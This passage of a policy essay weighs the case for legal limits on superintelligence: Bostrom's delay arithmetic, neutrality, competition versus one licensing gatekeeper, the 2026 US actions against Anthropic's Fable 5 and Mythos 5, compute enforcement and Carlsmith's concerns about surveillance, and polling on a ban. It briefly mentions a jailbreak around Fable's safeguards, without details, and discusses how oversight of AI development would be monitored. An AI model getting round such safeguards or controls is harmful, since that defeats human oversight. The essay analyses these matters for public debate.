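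If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a starting risk of 5% justifies no delay in launching, 20% justifies a delay of about eight months, and 50% justifies a little over nine years. Very slow safety research also favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

But his value for m₀ looks too high for short delays. A yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, while Bostrom says 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. With that lower rate, the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right answer under his other assumptions is between eight months and 11 years.

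Other assumptions also move the date. People who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, because a life of 1,400 years attracts them less. If superintelligence would also make life much better, they should launch sooner. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a very advanced system exists, because researchers could then study that system directly. He would move quickly until that point, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. That timing fits a limit on releasing very advanced systems much better than a low limit on training, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

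The two papers are consistent, because Bostrom counts different people in each. In 2003 he already said that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed. Even effective altruists who count all of humanity's future don't always favour a long delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

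Critics are right that a permanent ban is harder to defend with these calculations if only the lives of people now alive count. The defence would need either a risk that stays very high however long the research continues, or another reason, such as wanting humanity to survive or refusing to be ruled by machines. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism hold those views.

All these sums simplify a great deal. They assume that AI would start saving lives as soon as it was launched, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that the limit would work. If development moved to another country, people would die because of the delay and no one would be safer. The sum of 30 million lives a year also counts every death equally, regardless of age, and leaves out everything AI might do besides preventing deaths.

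The biggest problem is that risk is hard to measure. The hypothetical safety tests in one of Bostrom's models usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and real tests may be no better. A regulator trying to detect a 0.37 percentage point change in risk would have to rely on judgement.

### Would having no limit be neutral?

Many liberal philosophers, including John Rawls and Charles Larmore, have argued that a government should be neutral between its citizens' ideas about what makes a life worth living. Larmore bases this on respect for people as beings who can think and act on reasons. He argues that if the state forces people to do something, it should be able to justify this to them as well as to its supporters (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*).

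Neutrality can apply to a government's reasons or to its results. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, writes that a policy violates neutrality of justification when the fundamental reason for it includes a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. Neutrality of effect is much harder to achieve. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, defines it as forbidding anything that would make a conception of the good more likely to flourish or die out.

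Almost no policy is neutral in its effects. Patten, following Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), points out that even basic freedoms make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to survive, because people can leave them. Liberals don't apologise for this or compensate anyone, so he concludes that they don't believe in a general duty to make policies neutral in their effects.

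Parliament could pass the same limit for a neutral reason or a partisan one. A limit that aims to stop AI from killing everyone passes the test of neutral justification, since almost any idea of a good life requires being alive. The same limit fails if its basic purpose is to keep people from merging with machines, which is one of Bernie Sanders's worries. It probably also fails if its purpose is to fill the galaxies with people. That purpose rests on a view about whose lives count rather than about how to live, but reasonable people disagree about it just as deeply.

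The same test applies to a decision to leave AI alone. A government has a neutral reason if it thinks people should be free to build what they like until they harm someone, but not if it thinks technological progress is the purpose of human life. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the White House's light-touch proposals of March 2026 rest on beliefs of their own, including that markets judge value fairly and that nobody can stop technology. She quotes David Sacks, who compared trying to stop it with "ordering the tides to stop".

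Smith's main concerns are discrimination and transparency, and she doesn't discuss superintelligence. Whether anyone can stop technology is also a factual question, and Sacks may be right about it. Smith's point about markets is stronger, because the belief that markets judge value fairly is a moral view that many people reject. A government that acts on that belief takes a side, even if it passes no law.

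Neither having a limit nor going without one would be neutral in its effects. A limit might deprive an 80-year-old of the chance to live much longer. If there were no limit and a company built a superintelligence, people who want humans to stay in charge of the world could not opt out.

A critic could answer that the natural baseline for measuring effects is a market with no special rule for AI. That choice of baseline also needs a defence, because governments already influence the market, for example by controlling chip exports and awarding military contracts.

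Patten's own version of neutrality helps the critics more. He thinks the state should treat conceptions of the good equally, even if some then do better than others. His example is a public field open to any team sport, although few local people want to play cricket. If the same idea applies to developers, a government that lets anyone build AI is neutral, even if only rich companies can afford to. But a ban that covers everyone also treats developers equally, while a licence that makes them track every user does not, because it rules out open weights.

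Joseph Raz rejects this kind of neutrality. He thinks governments may promote good ways of life, and that some valuable parts of our culture might not survive unless they do. On his view, a legislature could openly decide that life under a superintelligence would be worse, and critics would have to show that it was wrong about that, not just that it had taken a side.

### Many builders or one gatekeeper

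Even when the law doesn't decide who builds AI, other people do, because a new laboratory needs investors, a supply of advanced chips and, in some cases, a government's goodwill. An investor can reject the laboratory for any reason, without explanation, and the laboratory has no right of appeal. Leaving the choice to the market would not keep effective altruists out of it, because they have also had influence there as founders of AI companies and investors in them.

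The critics answer that investors compete with one another. A laboratory that one investor rejects for foolish or sectarian reasons can try another, but it cannot go to a second licensing authority, so that authority's mistakes bind everyone. Competing builders can also limit one another's power, because customers and governments can go elsewhere if one builder behaves badly.

This is a serious argument, and some people who worry about extinction accept part of it. One of Carlsmith's main concerns about international limits is that many would concentrate power. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could push the world in a more totalitarian direction, and that a single international body with wide discretion might put off superintelligence forever.

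The argument's strength depends on how many builders there are and how close their abilities stay. Sacks himself describes the market as a duopoly. If the first builder of a superintelligence could then outpace or disable the others, the competition would end with one unelected winner. The critics would have a much better case if several companies reached similar abilities at about the same time.

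Having more builders also makes an accident more likely. If five companies each have an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and the expected loss rises from 82 million lives with one company to about 400 million. The increase would be smaller if all five made the same mistakes, since a flaw that was harmless in one system would then probably be harmless in the others. How much competition someone wants therefore depends partly on whether they are more afraid of an accident or of a tyrant, which competition protects against.

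Without a rule, governments may also end up with builders that none of them would have chosen under calmer conditions. Carlsmith illustrates this with two rival countries and made-up percentages. Extinction is 50% likely if the first country builds superintelligence before the second, 60% if the second gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly. Both might prefer to go slowly, but if either expects the other to race, it has a reason to race as well, and each will back whichever company can build fastest. A government that doubts the danger would race anyway.

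### Does it matter who makes the argument?

If an argument for a limit has true premises and sound reasoning, it doesn't matter who made it popular. The expected loss from a 1% risk is 82 million lives whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Steve Bannon calculates it. Likewise, Marc Andreessen would profit from a world without limits, but his arguments against them could still be correct.

An official's philosophy matters when people have to rely on the official's judgement and can't check it. Suppose a regulator's staff estimate that refusing a permit for another year would cut the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. An official who counts only people now alive, and needs a cut of 0.47 points to justify the delay, would grant the permit. A longtermist who needs only 0.1 would refuse it. Because they would decide differently on the same facts, an applicant has good reason to ask what the official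 believes.

That would make the longtermist stricter with every applicant, without favouring any of them. Favouritism is more likely earlier, when someone has to produce the estimate of 0.2. An official might trust a company's safety team more because the company's staff had read the same books and worked at the same institutes as the official had, without meaning to favour the company. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting in law how much safer a year's delay must make people, and by having officials with different outlooks check the estimates.

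Like philosophy, age and health could bias an official. Bostrom points out that healthy people who are not old have time to wait for superintelligence, so a body made up of them might keep delaying it. Effective altruists tend to be young, but an ordinary panel of healthy officials in their forties might lean the same way. Without a limit, executives would have to judge the same tiny changes in risk before each launch, and many would be tempted to go ahead because they own shares that would be worth more if they did.

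## What happens to these powers when governments change?

Officials can apply their philosophy only while they have the job, and the politicians who appoint them can lose elections. Premise 4 therefore holds only if a movement that helped to write a limit on AI keeps getting its way after its allies leave office. No country has enforced a ban on advanced AI, so the evidence is indirect. The US government has used other powers against AI companies since 2025, and in 2001 it limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research on moral grounds.

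### From counting chips to using force

If a country banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, its officials would first have to find the computers that could do one. This takes little judgment for large clusters. The 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips that could reach the threshold in about 23 days would alone draw about 7 megawatts, which would show up in an electricity company's records. Officials can also follow chips by serial number, the method that R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes for exports of physical goods. A lower threshold makes the search much harder, and somebody has to decide how small a cluster is worth looking for. A hundred of the same chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 230 days, and they would draw only 70 kilowatts, which an office building could supply.

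The owners of large clusters would then report their chips and planned training runs. Checking these reports against sales records and power use would be routine, but officials would have to choose which discrepancies justified a site visit.

Technology could make inspections depend less on judgment. Carlsmith mentions "attested training", which lets an outsider verify what a developer trained, and chips that reveal their location. But an inspector who found a huge computing job labelled as weather forecasting would still have to decide whether to believe the label and how much of the company's secret code to read first.

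A rule could stop a training run automatically at the limit. Officials who suspected a violation earlier would find it harder to decide whether to halt the run. An innocent developer would lose weeks of work on very expensive machines if they halted it wrongly, but if they waited for proof, the developer might already have the finished model. Officials would then have to decide whether to make the developer delete the weights.

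The law fixes the maximum penalty, but prosecutors choose whom to charge. They could prosecute one developer and let another settle quietly, which would be an easy way for a government to favour a developer without changing the law.

Heads of government decide whether to take measures against other countries, and none of these measures is automatic. A government can withhold chips, impose sanctions or sabotage a foreign data centre, and Carlsmith thinks the threat of a cyberattack or military strike may have to back an international agreement. He also suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centres where others could attack them if the agreement collapsed.

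The people who write the threshold have the most influence over the initial counting. Prosecutors, ministers and presidents make the later decisions, which need more judgement, and many of them lose their jobs when the government changes.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Congress had passed no law to license them. Both were versions of the same model. Fable was open to the public and had extra safeguards against misuse. Anthropic offered Mythos, which had some of those safeguards removed, to a much smaller group.

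According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the trouble began when a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts of the incident. David Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find.

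On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

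The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, officials had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

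The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible, though he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the controls did not already cover it.

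On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos. Four days later he lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, 18 days after imposing them, and wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government therefore gained some of a licensing authority's influence over models that did not yet exist.

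Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the normal process (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

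These events make premise 4 harder to defend. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei published a call for a government power to block models, with protection against political favouritism. Officials then blocked the best models of his own company, Anthropic, without the kind of statutory process he wanted. His support for such a power did not give Anthropic control over how officials used it.

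The episode is only a partial test, because the order restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It also shows that officials depend on whoever brings them evidence. Amazon's report started the process, and next time the report could come from an evaluator with ties to effective altruism. But Amazon didn't choose the remedy or write the list of trusted partners.

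### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Four months earlier the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had tried to punish Anthropic over a contract. The department had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

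The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute escalated. On 24 February Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Amodei's concerns were understandable, but gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would call it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

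Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. It won on most of its claims in California on 27 August. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic because the company had criticised it in public. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also thought it inconsistent to call the company a saboteur days after threatening to declare it essential.

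Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepted that courts should review such decisions but thought the judge had undervalued a practical problem. He argued that commanders can't be certain what their software will do if the vendor reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That is a good reason for the military to buy from another vendor, but a much weaker reason to forbid an aircraft-parts maker from using Claude in its accounts department.

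On 25 September a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's other label by two votes to one (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026)). The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" one. The majority held that this included training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. The judges also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The ruling covers the Defense Department's own work and leaves other agencies free to buy Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still going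 on in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)).

Officials' power therefore depended on a few words in a statute. National Law Review warns that, on the majority's reading, the government could label an ordinary software company a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. A licensing law that defined danger just as loosely would give a hostile official wide discretion to refuse a permit.

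Still, the Pentagon could not stop Anthropic from building AI. The appeals court noted that the company's reported value had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A company that can survive losing even a very large customer might not survive losing permission to train a model.

### The order against "woke AI"

The same administration had already used its buying power to influence the output of AI systems. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out. Its supporters can fairly argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for a model that changes the race of historical figures for political reasons, which the order cites as a real case.

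Deciding whether an answer about immigration or policing is neutral takes more judgment than checking a date, and the officials who decide work for a president with strong views on both issues. A later president could keep the order's wording and find a different set of models biased.

The order applies only to federal purchases, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. Companies can also make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, without changing the models the public uses. But if a licensing authority applied a similar test, a company whose model failed could not sell it privately either.

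The officials behind these three actions used their powers for their own purposes, not to carry out effective altruism's wishes. Hegseth is one of the movement's critics, and the movement had no obvious stake in the order on woke AI.

### The stem-cell line

In an older case, opponents of abortion persuaded President George W. Bush to limit public funding for research on embryonic stem cells. These cells can turn into almost any kind of tissue, which makes them valuable for medical research, but in 2001 scientists obtained them by destroying human embryos. The opponents wanted no public money spent on this. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise, under which the government would fund research only on stem-cell lines that already existed. He said there were more than 60, but only about 21 became available to researchers.

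The threshold was the date of the announcement, so checking whether a laboratory's cells came from before it took almost no judgement. Choosing that date was a moral decision. Bush wanted to avoid rewarding anyone for destroying more embryos, and no experiment could have shown whether he was right.

President George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics after he had limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. In February 2004 the White House did not renew the terms of two members, the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, who had both opposed a moratorium on cloning embryos for research. Blackburn said she lost her place because of her views. The chairman, Leon Kass, denied that politics was the reason. Either way, the council had not set the funding limit. Critics of AI regulation who look for effective altruists on advisory panels may likewise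 be looking at people appointed after the main decision.

Bush's limit never applied to private money, and in November 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research, although lawsuits held up much of the spending until 2007. Congress voted in 2006 and again in 2007 to fund work on newer cells, but Bush vetoed both bills. President Barack Obama removed the limit in March 2009, seven years and seven months after Bush had set it.

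One restriction survived because Obama could not repeal it by himself. In the 1990s Congress had banned federal funding for the destruction of embryos, and it renewed the ban every year. If AI follows the same pattern, a limit in an executive order will last only as long as presidents support it, as Joe Biden's AI order did. A limit in a statute can outlast several presidents, but each of them will appoint the people who apply it.

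The comparison is flawed because a mistaken limit on AI would be harder to escape. Bush only withheld federal money for stem cell research, so California could sell bonds to fund it. A federal ban on training would make the work itself a crime, whoever paid for it.

### Does this answer the critics?

The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that effective altruists would choose who builds AI regardless of who was in office. The administration whose officials restricted Fable treats the movement as an enemy, and the company they restricted is the one that the movement's critics most often link to effective altruism. Anyone who believes a licensing board would quietly obey effective altruists has to explain why this government would appoint or tolerate such a board.

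But a critic can reply that a friendlier president might. Bush never took orders from the anti-abortion movement, yet he set a limit close to the one it wanted and kept it despite opposition from majorities in both houses of Congress. A president who shared the AI safety community's ideas could do much the same with a compute threshold. Premise 4 is more believable if it claims only that the movement gets its way while it has an ally in the White House. Career officials might extend its influence a little beyond that.

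A new government might also be unable to undo the damage by restoring a laboratory's permit. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, if a government kept one laboratory out for a four-year term, the computing needed would halve six times, and rivals who kept their methods secret would need only 1/64 as much as before.

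The cases should worry the critics' political allies more than effective altruists. Sacks fears that a department for approving AI models would become a censor under a Democratic government. Yet he defended the order against Fable in June, which let officials restrict a model by private letter before any court had reviewed the matter. A Democratic Commerce Secretary could send the same kind of letter to xAI. Conservatives therefore have good reason to fear a gatekeeper, but they should fear one under any government with a grudge, including a government they voted for.

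### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some opponents would object to a limit even if no movement had asked for one. They argue that a government strong enough to stop everyone from building superintelligence would be strong enough to do much else. It would know where the chips were and what people used them for, and it might also have to watch researchers. A ruler with these powers could use them against political opponents, or secretly break the ban and keep the technology.

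Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this objection in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page called *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* They say governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, as they did with chemical weapons, and that one more ban would be "a drop in the bucket". They also argue that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that an AI ban that started now would intrude on ordinary people no more than nuclear controls do, because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. The treaties they want would also bar governments from building superintelligence.

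Governments already have this power, as Lutnick's letter proves. But the letter also shows officials stretching an old power to cover something new, which is what the objectors fear. The nuclear comparison is even weaker, because plutonium has to be physically moved, while a better training method fits in a short document and anyone who reads it can use it.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. They say that in ten years people might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop if humanity allows more research into chips and algorithms, and that humanity doesn't have to allow it. So their ban stays unintrusive only if it also stops that research. Governments can find a data centre using satellites and sales records, but finding a few mathematicians with a good idea might require something closer to reading their messages.

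Carlsmith sees this problem more clearly. He cites an estimate that a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had paused, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, or AI might speed it up. He thinks governments could enforce limits on computing for at least a few years, but he calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing forbidden research "extremely scary". He cites the Soviet Union as a warning because it ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against such weapons.

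He worries less about rules inside one country. He points out that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. A licensing authority could likewise grant or refuse licences without owning an AI system, and several companies could go on competing. Governments already regulate new technologies, so he sees the danger in that kind of power as one people live with.

That reply doesn't fit the events of 2026 very well. An aviation regulator has little interest in what passengers do after they land, but the US government wants to use frontier models in war and has threatened a company for refusing its terms. If the same government issued licences, it could hint that the company would get one sooner if it dropped its restrictions on surveillance. A separate licensing agency might help, but Commerce and Defense are already separate departments, and Hegseth publicly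 celebrated what Commerce had done to Anthropic.

Carlsmith is more worried about the international case, because checking that a more powerful system is safe before a country may build it may require reading that country's most valuable secrets. If one inspector works for a rival, the secrets leak and secret projects elsewhere get better. Countries could share everything, but the leading country would hate that. They could merge their work into a single project or let the strongest state police the rest, but both would concentrate power. They could also forbid all further progress, which avoids the inspections but leaves no way to approve a system that turns out to be safe.

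He suggests splitting oversight among several independent bodies and making them work in public. He also notes that unrestricted AI development could put enormous power in the hands of one company or government, and that a slowdown would give democracies time to prepare. These are reasonable points, but he says the question of whether restraint would increase or reduce the concentration of power overall is beyond the scope of his essay. Someone who fears tyranny more than extinction needs that answer before agreeing to a limit. He also wants governments to build the means of restraint before they know whether they will need it, so some future government would inherit the monitoring system even if the danger never came.

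## What would make a limit legitimate?

Premise 5, that effective altruism has no right to choose who builds advanced AI, is hard to dispute, since nobody elected the movement. But governments often adopt rules that campaigners asked for, such as bans on smoking in restaurants, and the campaigners' lack of authority doesn't make those rules illegitimate. So the premise weakens the case for a limit only if the movement's preferences bind developers without a process that gives other people reason to accept the result.

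### Consent, reasons and appeal

Suppose an official refuses a permit to the laboratory that wants to publish its weights. The founders could fairly ask who gave the official that power, what it is for and where they can appeal. Political philosophers look for the answers in three places:

- consent, which a legislature gives on voters' behalf and can withdraw
- reasons that people with different outlooks can accept
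- fair procedure, which includes published rules, an explanation and a chance to appeal

A rule can have one of these and lack another. An elected administration restricted Fable, and most people accept that a government should prevent cyberattacks, but the letter gave Anthropic no details to dispute. MIRI's draft treaty has more detailed rules, but a French laboratory would have to obey them even though France could not vote on changing them.

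Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, draws similar distinctions in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He asks what people use power for, how they use it and whether they are the right people to have it. He argues that a good purpose is not enough, and that those who hold power owe an explanation to the whole community as well as to the person they refused.

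Some supporters of a limit might answer that experts on AI risk should decide because they know more. Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) partly supports them. Raz thinks an authority is normally legitimate if following its orders helps people act on the reasons they already have better than using their own judgement would. A laboratory that doesn't want to help anyone make a biological weapon might do well to obey an evaluator who is better at spotting the danger.

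David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people doesn't make someone their boss. His objection is strongest where the question is partly moral. An evaluator may know whether a model can design a virus, but has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept in return for new medicines. Raz's argument also depends on experts having a good record, and nobody has a record of judging superintelligence.

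Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under President Biden, applied this worry to AI in a 2023 Science editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*. They argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe AI should follow. They wanted researchers to study AI together with the people and institutions around it. A licensing board of alignment researchers would fall short of that standard even if every member were honest and right about the technology.

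A company's board would fail that test too, and nobody elected Sam Altman or Dario Amodei either. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AI with general human abilities at all. Critics of a limit can reply that people don't need permission to run a lawful business, and that anyone who stops them needs a justification. That principle is good for most businesses, but it is weaker when the business might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

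### The October 2025 statement

The open letter on superintelligence that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed is the best-known attempt to show that people with different outlooks want the same limit. The text is a single sentence. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives two conditions for lifting it:

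- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement now has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories listed in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, two American evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope.

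These people gave different reasons. Robinson wrote about dignity and justice, while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary. John Rawls called it an "overlapping consensus" when people support the same principle from within their own beliefs. An AI safety group wrote the sentence and gathered the names, so the letter shows the movement's skill at organising, but it would be strange to call Beck and Robinson the movement's instruments.

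The statement has broad support partly because it lacks detail. Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that any real policy based on the statement "would not feel nice to sign". Ball thought a ban would need a global body with dangerous powers, and he didn't see how research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence forever. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

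Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements because they let people discover that others share their concern before they argue about plans. The signatories describe the statement differently. Mowshowitz thinks it would leave ordinary AI development alone, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures.

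Alexander's defence works for a petition but not for a law, because the two conditions leave the most important decisions open. Nobody has specified how many scientists make a consensus, which fields they should come from or which country's public has to agree. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

The second condition also treats the two sides unequally. If a legislature imposed the ban with 51% support and "strong" buy-in meant 60%, 41% of the public could keep the ban in place. Many constitutions require a supermajority to change important rules, and the same requirement might be justified for a decision that nobody could reverse. But supporters would have to defend that minority veto openly.

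### How the wording changes the polls

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and then rated lists of benefits and risks. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe.

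*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the summary by the sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, adds the two groups together to get 64%. That is a fair measure of support for the statement, though it combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a safety test. Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone except the 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible", including people who weren't sure and about 11% who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes.

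Respondents also judged several policies separately. 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers proved the technology safe. At least 37% therefore supported both (73 + 64 − 100), although a company can't develop something slowly while it is pausing. Many people probably wanted more caution and supported any policy that seemed cautious.

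*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the think tank AI Policy Institute, shows how much poll answers depend on the alternative offered. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies. A month before the midterms, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a simpler question about the speed of AI development, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

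| Pollster | What people could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Superhuman AI never, or only once confirmed controllable and safe | 30% never, 34% once safe |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
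| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, at about the right speed or too slowly | 64%, 27%, 8% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation. Campaigners for the ban and their opponents could each accurately quote the figure that suits them. The institute concludes that voters were mostly rejecting a lack of rules.

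The 82% is harder to interpret. People find it easier to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement than to choose between two policies, and AI "smarter than humans" is a narrower category than AI more powerful than today's models. The standards option included preventing AI from escaping human control, so people could choose it expecting the main benefit of a ban without its drawbacks. If no company could meet such a standard for a superintelligence, the standard would amount to a ban. ControlAI wants something closer to a ban on superintelligence with ordinary rules for everything else, and none of these questions offered that option.

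Surveys by sponsors with less stake in the outcome had similar results. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted to stop it completely. The University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the program's director concluded that the public was wary of government regulation but warier of AI without constraints.

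Bryson Gillette's question closest to premise 5 asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, national regulators a close second and the companies fourth. This gives some support to a board of experts. But people who choose "scientific organisations" may be picturing something like a national academy of sciences, and they might answer differently if they knew that many AI safety specialists shared funders and a social circle. Sixty-five percent thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. The public seems to share the critics' fear of a powerful few, though this question was about the power of those who build AI.

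### A popular cause that few voters put first

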